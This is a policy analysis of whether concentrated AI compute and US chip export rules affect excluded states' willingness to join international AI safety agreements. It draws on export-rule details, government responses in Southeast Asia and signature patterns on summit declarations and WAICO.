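# Do compute hierarchies undermine support for international AI safety agreements?

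## Compute hierarchies, safety agreements and what it means to join one

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A few states own most of it or decide who may buy it, while export rules and cost keep other states from getting large amounts. A compute hierarchy is the resulting ranking of states, and an excluded state is one near the bottom. An excluded state may have good engineers and a government AI strategy but cannot get the chips.

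An international AI safety agreement would commit states to limit, test or monitor dangerous AI development. As of late 2026, no binding agreement exists. The states with the compute would probably write the first draft, since they have the laboratories it would regulate and the chips to bargain with. It is unclear whether excluded states would then support the agreement, which matters because some of them could undermine it.

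Compute matters so much to AI safety agreements because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make and ship, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use four properties of compute to see who is building what and to stop reckless projects. Outsiders can detect a large training run, since it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can keep chips from a buyer, officials can count them, and very few firms can make them. But a government that can withhold chips for safety can also withhold them for advantage, and an excluded state has no easy way to tell which motive is at work. The paper lists the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

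### Who has the compute

The newest estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running series by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Using customs records, Epoch's researchers reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, instead added up the electrical capacity of individual data centres. They found 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. From published building plans, they project that by 2030 the United States will have 73% of capacity, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom together will have 81%.

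China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. A projection based on published plans probably lacks this information too.

A rounder figure of 90% for the United States and China together can refer either to the compute located in the two countries or to the data centres their companies operate. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15% (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips). The fall from that combined 90% to the newer 82% doesn't necessarily mean that compute has spread out, because the older estimate covered known clusters and the newer one is based on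 tracking chips through customs. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, regardless of where the data centres are.

The usual count of countries that host AI compute comes from *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a census of nine public cloud providers covering roughly 70% of the market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) with AI chips, spread over 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had chips suited to training models, while the other nine could only run models trained elsewhere. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only host in Africa. ITU, citing the same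 study, puts the number of host countries at 32 and counts more than 150 countries with no AI compute.

OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the census method records which types of chip a location offers, but not how many. This limits its use for ranking states. The United States and the European Union had similar counts of AI-equipped regions, at 26 and 27, but the power figures show a large gap between them.

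Hosting data centres also gives a state only limited control over compute. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between where compute is located, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the firm that supplies the chips. A state can host a lot of compute even if its companies own none of the data centres and supply none of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A host state does have jurisdiction, so its laws apply to the data centres on its territory and its police can enter them.

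### Signing is the cheapest part

Buy-in is a state's willingness to sign an agreement, carry it out, admit inspectors and remain a party to it. These are separate decisions, often made years apart, and a state can stop at any of them.

Signing an agreement takes a minister a flight and some political attention. Carrying it out means passing laws, making data-centre operators report large training runs, and perhaps stopping a project that a national company wants. Admitting inspectors is harder still, because foreigners who can tell what a cluster is computing may also learn commercial or military secrets. Sastry and colleagues identify such leaks as a risk of monitoring compute. Staying in the agreement becomes harder when a government changes, or when a state that had no compute at signing acquires some and finds that the limits now apply to it. Counting signatures therefore tends to overstate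 support, which is dangerous for a safety agreement because members may relax their own precautions in the false belief that others are keeping their promises.

### Would an agreement miss the excluded states?

There is a reasonable case that an AI safety agreement could work without wide support. A state without chips cannot train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), whether or not it supports the treaty. So few states control the chip supply that they could, in principle, agree on terms among themselves and impose them on everyone else by refusing to sell. Buyers would have few alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. On this view, an agreement between the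 United States and China, backed by the chipmaking states, would cover most of what matters, and other states' signatures would add little.

But chips can be resold across borders. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit of compute) into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's compute, though the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Some of the chips seem to pass through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A supplier can refuse a Chinese buyer by itself, but it needs the help of Malaysian customs to stop the resale.

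People can also use chips without importing them. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing time in data centres outside China. Someone could therefore carry out a dangerous training run in a country that has no AI developer of its own, and the host government would be the one with the legal power to inspect. More states are moving into that position. Xie and colleagues project that the electricity used by AI data centres will grow about eightfold in Malaysia and nearly tenfold in India between 2024 and 2030.

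Other kinds of leverage are slower or more diffuse. Some excluded states have minerals or energy, and Brookings (2026) counts both among the choke points that lead it to recommend alliances over self-sufficiency. All excluded states have votes, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a formal seat (Gill and Dhar, *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*), so a text that the poorer majority dislikes will have difficulty becoming a global norm. Some excluded states will also be able to build advanced AI later. ITU cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image classification halved every nine months. The largest investors still reach each new capability first, but a capability that only two states can build today may be within reach of twenty in a few years, and by then withholding chips will not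 stop them.

Both arguments hold, but for different states and at different times. An agreement signed soon could do without most of the 150 countries that have no AI data centres. It could not easily do without the countries that host data centres or serve as transit points, such as Malaysia, which does both. Their governments can therefore demand concessions that a state without data centres or ports cannot. An agreement meant to last for decades would need many more of the countries without data centres.

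### Why a state might refuse

One complaint is that the terms are unfair. Imran Khalid, a columnist in the *Mail & Guardian*, in June 2026 described developing nations as passive observers at the OECD and the G7, groups of richer states where much AI rule-making happens. He argues that Western and Chinese bodies write standards that protect their own industries, and that late developers must then adopt those standards to keep their access to foreign markets. His opinion piece is evidence that this grievance exists, but not of how many governments would act on it.

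Even a state that feels no resentment may decline to join an agreement because the work of membership outweighs the benefit. Gill and Dhar contrast two engineers working on the same crop forecasts, one in London who can rerun her model every half hour and one in Lagos who may wait days between runs. A treaty limiting the largest training runs would neither restrict nor help the engineer in Lagos, but her government would still have to find officials to write the reports and attend the meetings.

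Finally, a competing power could promise chips, data centres or models with fewer conditions attached. Huawei's small chip output currently limits how much hardware China could supply, but a supplier short of chips can still provide trained models, which cost almost nothing to copy.

Each of these motives calls for a different remedy. A state that objects to how the agreement was drafted may want a say in the drafting, and an offer of money could offend it. A state that finds the terms poor wants better terms. If a state is holding out because of a rival's offer, the drafters have to watch what the rival does next. These motives are hard to tell apart because a complaint about justice sounds better than a request for payment, so governments have good reason to talk about fairness whatever their motive. The terms a state eventually accepted are usually better evidence of its motive than its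 statements while refusing.

### Legitimacy

Scholars of international relations discuss the fairness complaint under the name of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and to encourage compliance through penalties or benefits. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. The sociological sense is the one that matters for buy-in, because a government acts on what it thinks of an agreement. In this sense, legitimacy is the belief among those bound by a rule that its makers were entitled to make it and that it is fair.

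That belief can come from both procedure (who took part and how they decided) and substance (what the institution achieves). *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, reports a widespread view that any standard of legitimacy must combine the two, and that neither reduces to the consent of states. Signing is a form of consent, so a signature cannot show whether the signatory thinks the rule is legitimate.

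Fair procedure and good results don't always go together in AI governance. If the United States and China wrote a treaty in private and it prevented a catastrophe, the results would be excellent, but nearly everyone who benefited would have been shut out of the process. A treaty that every UN member had debated, but that included no means of verification, would have the opposite fault. Gill and Dhar lean towards procedure when they write that an AI summit held in Delhi brings "a different form of legitimacy" because a host in the Global South (the developing countries) can speak to most of the world's people. Gill works for the UN, which has an obvious interest in that view. Yet they concede in the same article that nobody has built what would turn participation into practical capability. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) traces unequal participation in governance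 partly to the shortage of computing infrastructure. Even with a seat at the negotiations, a delegate who has no engineers at home to advise her has little influence.

### A participation test

The motives for joining and refusing fit into one sum. A state joins if

A + S + R > C + O

where A is the access to compute or AI systems that it gains by joining, S is the safety added by its own joining, R is standing (the respect and influence that come with membership), C is the cost of compliance, and O is what it could get by staying outside.

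S includes only the extra safety that depends on a state's own conduct. If the large powers stop building dangerous systems, a small state is safer whether or not it signs, so that safety gives it no reason to join. For most excluded states S will be small, and telling them how grave the danger is will not raise it much.

The example below is a middle-income state that hosts foreign-owned data centres and has an offer from a rival supplier. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

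| | Opening offer | More access | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access gained (A) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Safety added by its own joining (S) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standing (R) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance costs (C) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside option (O) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 against 7 | 8 against 7 | 5 against 4 |
| Decision | Refuses | Joins | Joins |

The state rejects the opening offer. The drafters can persuade it to sign by adding three points of access, or by threatening a penalty that removes the three points it would have had outside the agreement. Both options make signing better than staying out by the same margin. A licence to import chips can serve as a reward if the state was not already receiving them, while the threat of withdrawing the licence can serve as a penalty if it was.

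The two signatories view the agreement very differently, though. The rewarded state nets 4 from membership (8 less its compliance costs), more than the 3 it could have had outside. The threatened state nets 1, which is 2 less than it could have had outside before the threat. Its government would welcome the agreement's collapse if that also ended the penalty.

Now suppose the state considers cheating in secret. If nobody notices, it saves its compliance costs of 4 and loses the 1 point of safety that its own good conduct provided, a net gain of 3. If inspectors catch it and the other members expel it, it falls back on its outside option. Under the threat, honesty is worth 1, undetected cheating 4 and expulsion 0, so the coerced state has sufficient reason to comply only if the chance of being caught is at least 75%.

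For the rewarded state, honesty is worth 4, undetected cheating 7 and expulsion 3, so the break-even probability of detection is again 75%. A benefit that a state receives regardless of its conduct until somebody proves a breach encourages it to sign but does very little to make it comply.

A benefit that a state receives only by doing what it promised can change the result. Suppose the three extra points are the skills its engineers acquire by testing AI models as the agreement requires. A state that skips the tests never acquires those skills, whether or not an inspector finds out. The value of undetected cheating then drops from 7 to 4, the same as honesty, and even a slight chance of being caught makes honesty the better choice. A penalty can't work this way, because someone has to discover the breach before imposing it. A belief that the rule is fair can also work without an inspector,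 if officials hold it strongly enough to consider breaking the rule bad in itself.

Real governments do not add up points, and their ministries would disagree about every entry. The entries also change over time. If the rival supplier later improves its offer from 3 to 5, the rewarded state scores 8 by staying and 9 by leaving, so it has a reason to leave an agreement it was glad to sign.

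## US chip export rules and how lower-ranked states responded, 2025–2026

In January 2025 and November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published rules that ranked other states by how freely they could buy AI chips. BIS is the branch of the Commerce Department that grants export licences (permissions to ship a controlled item to a named buyer or country). Neither rule was about joining a safety agreement, but the responses to them show how governments behave when a stronger state controls their supply of compute and writes the terms without them. A state would be in much the same position if the United States drafted a safety agreement without it.

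The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers in October 2022, and a year later it extended the restrictions to Middle Eastern countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad, according to a timeline in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Most other states could still buy as many chips as they could afford.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips going to almost any country. It put states in three groups. Companies in the top group, 18 allied countries including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy with few restrictions. The bottom group was China, Russia and the other states under a US arms embargo, whose buyers could expect to be refused a licence. The middle group was everyone else, well over 100 countries, each capped at the equivalent of about 50,000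 H100s through 2027.

A buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without counting towards its country's cap, and companies that met US security standards could apply for far more. The White House also said that a government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as access for places "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

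A safety agreement might similarly offer excluded states compute in exchange for accepting some conditions. But the Diffusion Rule's conditions mostly guarded chips and trained models against theft and resale. A state could meet all of them without restricting what its companies trained.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. BIS never enforced it, so no one was denied chips for exceeding a cap. Governments in early 2025 were reacting to the prospect of denial, and nobody found out whether states would take the bargain.

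Many lower-ranked states reacted badly to the rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies before the reversal. Only ten of the EU's 27 member states were in the top group, and the European Commission publicly objected to the limits on the rest. So a ranking can offend even friendly states placed in the middle of it. It's harder to say how many of these states would have resisted if doing so had hurt them, because protesting carried little risk and the American companies selling the chips were protesting too.

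BIS then took 18 months to write a replacement. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but seemed free to rent time on them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies in Southeast Asia built data centres to meet that demand, and commentators regularly named Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

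### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the replacement rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The new rule abolishes the three groups and the caps. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion in these five countries, meaning that chips sold there end up with a forbidden buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list.

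The table below shows the new ranking, based on three law firms' summaries: A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A presumption of approval means BIS expects to grant the licence unless it finds a reason not to.

| Destination | Do exporters need a licence? | How BIS judges applications |
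|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including close US allies | Only if the data centre does large-scale work for companies from embargoed states | Case by case |
| Most states on older US watch lists for national security or missile technology | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Yes, unless only preapproved companies take part | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer is US-owned | Case by case |
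| 24 states under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial, except for some weaker chips going to China or Macau |

The 2025 ranking was based mostly on alliances, while the new one is based on suspected chip leaks, which produces some odd results. Exporters now start from a better position when selling to Saudi Arabia, which is on the missile list, than to Singapore. The UAE, a suspect destination a few years ago, gets its favourable terms from a separate rule that BIS wrote for it in July 2026. The bottom group includes Haiti, Cambodia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which are under arms embargoes unrelated to AI.

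For the five named countries, BIS weighs the effect on US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). A government's cooperation is therefore a factor in whether its companies get chips. BIS also lists penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the US export system.

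Companies in Singapore had been buying advanced chips without a licence for more than two years, so the new licence requirement counts as a penalty in the participation test. Cooperation may restore some of the access they have lost.

### Who may own the chips

The exemption for US-owned buyers may matter more to these countries than the licence requirement. Exporters can send chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as they file a monthly report naming the parties, the final destination, and the type and number of chips. A Malaysian company building a data centre in the same place needs a licence. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the result as a two-tier environment that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators.

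So the rule need not reduce the amount of compute in the five countries, but it does affect who owns it. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said the rule would affect anyone who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects (national efforts to build AI under local control). Those who rent from an American cloud provider would notice less. Under Hawkins and colleagues' distinction between where compute is and who owns it, a country could keep its data centres and still move down the hierarchy by renting compute instead of owning it.

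The rule also gives chip designers based in the five countries fewer ways to get advanced chips made without US approval. This makes it harder for a country that can't buy American chips to design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. Holland & Knight note that even Israeli designers now need individual approval.

### The worldwide limit, in chips

The other main part of the rule applies everywhere, including in allied countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to a company that is based in an embargoed state or has its ultimate parent there. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies.

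TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 chips, roughly 1.5% of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-group country to import by the end of 2027.

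The limit still allows enough computing power to train a substantial model. If 750 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 10²⁵ above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Frontier developers use far larger clusters.

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but chips that can't exchange data quickly are much less useful for training a single large model. The limit also covers customers from third countries that train models for a Chinese company, and chips installed years ago if the operator later changes customers. Systems that only recommend products or content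 are exempt if the supplier files a report.

BIS relies on companies for much of the enforcement. An exporter must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide that information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. This makes it riskier to hide a customer, even where no inspector visits. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

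BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along, because the 2023 controls already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call this kind of claim contestable, and many people in the industry had thought that renting was allowed. Earlier, in May 2026, BIS had issued guidance confirming that the 2023 controls cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

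An excluded state offered a safety agreement might conclude from this that it can't know what it is signing if another party can reinterpret the text and apply the new reading retroactively.

### How governments responded

Singapore's government replied within hours. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the measure and talking to US officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered the same day to facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to get around them.

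Wong also disputed how much of the problem was Singapore's. Nvidia had attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most of the sales were made there only on paper, and the chips went straight to other countries. He thought Singapore could manage losing some of that trade. He was more worried about the chips used by local companies and data centres, and said his government already knew exactly how they were deployed. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, then met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, and both sides praised their past cooperation.

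Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the new rule, although he did not yet know how it would affect their financing. Malaysia had an economic reason to object, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, much of it in an industry that grew by serving Chinese customers. A week before the rule came out, Johari had announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

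China condemned the rule, as expected of its main target. We can infer little about excluded states from this, since China would probably help write a serious safety agreement.

Singapore and Malaysia are not fully representative of Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore's economy depends on its reputation as a trusted place to do business, and Malaysia has a large data-centre industry to protect. Brazil and Indonesia have more political room to object because they belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. Hendrichs told CNA that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia, which gives Brazil stronger grounds to object than the Southeast Asian countries have.

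### Did denial buy cooperation?

One reading of these events is that US pressure worked. The best evidence is Malaysia, which twice made concessions after signs of such pressure. In July 2025, while US officials were reportedly drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Its disclosure plan came in November 2026, when lawyers and companies already expected some new US rule.

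The dates fit Singapore less well. Its police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. In June 2025, Singapore worked with US officials on an on-site check at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that the United States suspected of diverting chips to China. By then, the Trump administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule and Singaporean buyers needed no licence. The threat of new controls may still have influenced the government, but it also had its own reasons to act, since false customs declarations are a crime in Singapore and a reputation for smuggling would hurt the rest of its trade.

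Most of this cooperation came before the denial and did not prevent it. Malaysia had introduced its permits and Singapore had helped with an American inspection, but BIS put both on the list. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation, despite repeated requests. A government such as Indonesia's or Brazil's might reasonably conclude that helping the United States brings little benefit.

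Malaysia's cooperation was probably real, but its permits applied to chips leaving the country, while much of the American worry was about chips that stayed. In one case that Mondaq describes, engineers from a Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, used American chips there to develop models, and planned to take the results home. The permits would not have stopped them because the chips never left Malaysia.

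The first licence decisions will be a better test of whether the US rewards cooperation. If BIS approves applications from Malaysia and Singapore faster than those from countries with less helpful governments, other governments will have a reason to cooperate. Until then, the burden falls on companies. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, reports that shipments to Singapore are stalling while suppliers work out what the rule requires. It also argues that companies that learn to comply early will gain an advantage as trusted traders.

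### Did it drive states to other suppliers?

The competing interpretation is that governments obeyed the chip rules because they had to, while looking for suppliers who would make fewer demands. Both interpretations can be true, since a state can let American inspectors in this year and plan to need fewer American chips in five years.

In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project built on Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the remarks almost immediately. The same month, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break US export rules, so switching suppliers carried a legal risk as well as a technical one. The episode suggests that some interest in a Chinese alternative existed in Malaysia and that American pressure could suppress it, at least in public.

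Huawei's small output is a further obstacle, since little will be left for other buyers if Chinese buyers want most of it. A state that has trouble getting licences is more likely to rent computing power from an American cloud provider in the short term, because the rule makes that the easiest option. So far, export denials may be pushing states towards American cloud providers more than towards Chinese suppliers.

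That could change as Chinese production grows. Governments and companies choose data-centre hardware years ahead, so a few weeks of reactions to the November rule can't settle the question. Mondaq's article, written before the rule came out, raised the possibility that the global supply chain could split into two camps. Orders for Chinese chips by state-backed projects in the five countries would be good evidence of such a split. Diplomatic memberships would be weaker evidence, since a government can join WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China initiated, and keep buying from Nvidia.

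American policy towards China also weakens the case for cooperating. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a US House committee. The chips were less advanced than the best available, and some may not have arrived. Still, the number approved is about 18 times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over nearly three years. A Thai official whose national computing project is waiting for a licence might doubt that the delay is meant to keep chips from China.

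### Obeying export controls and joining an agreement

Obeying export controls differs from joining a safety agreement because the November rule binds companies that handle American technology, whatever their governments think of it. Johari could tell Malaysian operators to comply without his government accepting any obligation of its own. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore has promised to limit what it does with AI or gained any say over what American companies train.

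The rule also restricts computing mainly according to who the customer is, and much less according to how dangerous the work is. BIS justifies the rule partly by the risk that advanced AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and a safety agreement would address some of the same dangers. But an American company could train a model with those abilities in its own data centre in Malaysia, and its supplier would only have to report the chips. A government could therefore accept the rule as a condition of doing business and still refuse a safety agreement, or resent the rule and still want limits on dangerous AI, especially if those limits also applied to the United States.

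Some effects of the rule could still be useful to a safety agreement. Data-centre operators now have to learn who their customers are and how much compute each one uses. Malaysia's disclosure plan would give its government a count of chips and a record of electricity use, both of which, according to Sastry and colleagues, help make large training runs visible. Singapore has offered to help foreign inspectors without signing any agreement, and inspection is normally one of the hardest things to get states to accept.

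But the inspections Singapore has offered the United States would cover only where chips are and who is using them. A safety inspector would also need to know what the chips are computing, which is more sensitive. Under some proposed AI treaties, states would get chips only if they agreed to that kind of inspection.

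## Which AI declarations and bodies states have joined or refused

Since 2023, governments have been able to join several international declarations and bodies on AI. Summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) each produced a declaration. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. In July 2026, China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Governments had to obey the US chip rules or see their companies lose supplies, but they could ignore any of these declarations and bodies without penalty. Their choices about which to join are therefore better evidence of what they want than their compliance with the chip rules, but the evidence is still weak because joining doesn't oblige a government to do much.

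### The summit declarations

The Bletchley text is the closest in subject to a safety agreement. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether someone misuses them or developers fail to control them. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write domestic policies suited to them, with each government free to choose its own approach.

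Signing the declaration placed almost no burden on an excluded state. It assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to developers of frontier models, and an excluded state has none to regulate. It also welcomes help for developing countries that want to build up their AI skills. In the participation test, compliance costs (C) were close to zero, so a small gain in standing (R) was enough to make signing worthwhile.

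Twenty-eight states and the European Union endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The official list is headed "The countries represented", so the countries that attended were also the ones that endorsed it, and the list shows no refusals. Britain chose the guests, so about 165 UN members had no opportunity to sign in 2023, and their absence is not evidence of their views. New Zealand, the only later addition on the list, joined in October 2024.

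At Seoul, 27 states and the EU signed a ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusion. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. The Paris statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, attracted about 60 signatures, including those of China and the summit's co-chair, India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Close to 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and dealt in large part with widening access to AI.

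The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the subject moved from catastrophic risk towards access and development. The hosts also invited more countries each time, so the growth doesn't show that excluded states will sign texts about access but not texts about danger. Nobody offered the Bletchley text to the states that joined later, so we don't know whether they would have signed it.

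The Global Index for AI Safety, which compares 40 countries, found that only six had signed all five of the main declarations it tracks. A country can be missing from a declaration because it refused to sign, had other priorities at the time or wasn't invited, so the figure doesn't measure opposition.

### Signatures by chip-rule group

The table below sorts signatures by the three groups of the January 2025 chip rule, which roughly show where each state stood in the compute hierarchy. Only invited states could sign the summit texts, while WAICO is open to every state. The table leaves out the New Delhi summit, where the three governments that had turned down an earlier summit text all signed.

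| Text or body | United States | Top group (18 allies) | Middle group (about 150 states) | Bottom group (24 states under a US arms embargo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | 11 signed | 15 signed | China signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | 11 signed | 15 signed | China attended without signing |
| Paris, 2025 | Refused | 16 signed, the UK refused | About 40 signed | At least 2 signed (China and Cambodia) |
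| WAICO, by August 2026 | Not signed | None signed | 27 signed | 10 signed |

The groups can't have caused the results in the first two rows, because the United States published the rule after Bletchley and Seoul. The Trump administration dropped the rule long before states signed WAICO. The groups here only indicate how much Washington trusted each state with compute.

The three governments that openly turned down a summit text were the United States, the United Kingdom and China. All three have frontier developers or hope to, so a declaration about AI could eventually disadvantage them. All 15 middle-group states at Bletchley signed, and 15 signed at Seoul, where Mexico joined and Brazil did not. If resentment of the compute hierarchy made states reject safety texts on principle, we would expect at least one or two of these states to have refused. But Britain and South Korea chose which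 states to invite, and hosts tend to invite governments they expect to agree.

Paris is a better test because delegations came from around 100 countries. Roughly 40 middle-group states signed, but a good number of governments attended without signing, and few of them explained why. A government with a grievance about compute had a reason to raise it in Paris and a large audience, so those that stayed silent more likely did not care much about the text. That is also a problem for anyone drafting an agreement, because a state that does not care about a text is unlikely to pay inspectors to enforce it.

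The groups differ sharply only in the WAICO row. No top-group state has signed, while about 18% of the middle group and 42% of the bottom group have. We would expect this pattern if exclusion from compute pushed states towards China, but also if states on bad terms with the United States joined bodies it stayed out of. Cuba, Nicaragua and Belarus, all in the bottom group, had fallen out with the United States long before anyone rationed AI chips.

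The middle group allows a slightly cleaner comparison, between states that Britain invited to Bletchley and states that it did not. If exclusion from Bletchley drove governments to join WAICO, the uninvited states should have joined at a much higher rate. Of the 15 invited states, three (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) have signed, or 20%. Of the roughly 135 uninvited states, 24 have signed, or about 18%. These figures show no sign that an invitation kept states away from the Chinese alternative, though with only 15 invited states, one more signature would raise their rate by seven percentage points.

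### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Every government has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so participation does not depend on an invitation. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed on terms for two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote.

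So the state with the most compute opposed the panel, and excluded states overwhelmingly supported it. The panel could matter to them because a government with no AI laboratory relies mostly on the companies and countries that build frontier models to learn how dangerous those models are. These governments may find reports from a panel they helped appoint easier to believe. But voting for the panel did not commit any state to limit or inspect anything. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, doubts that either UN body can lead to binding rules, and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

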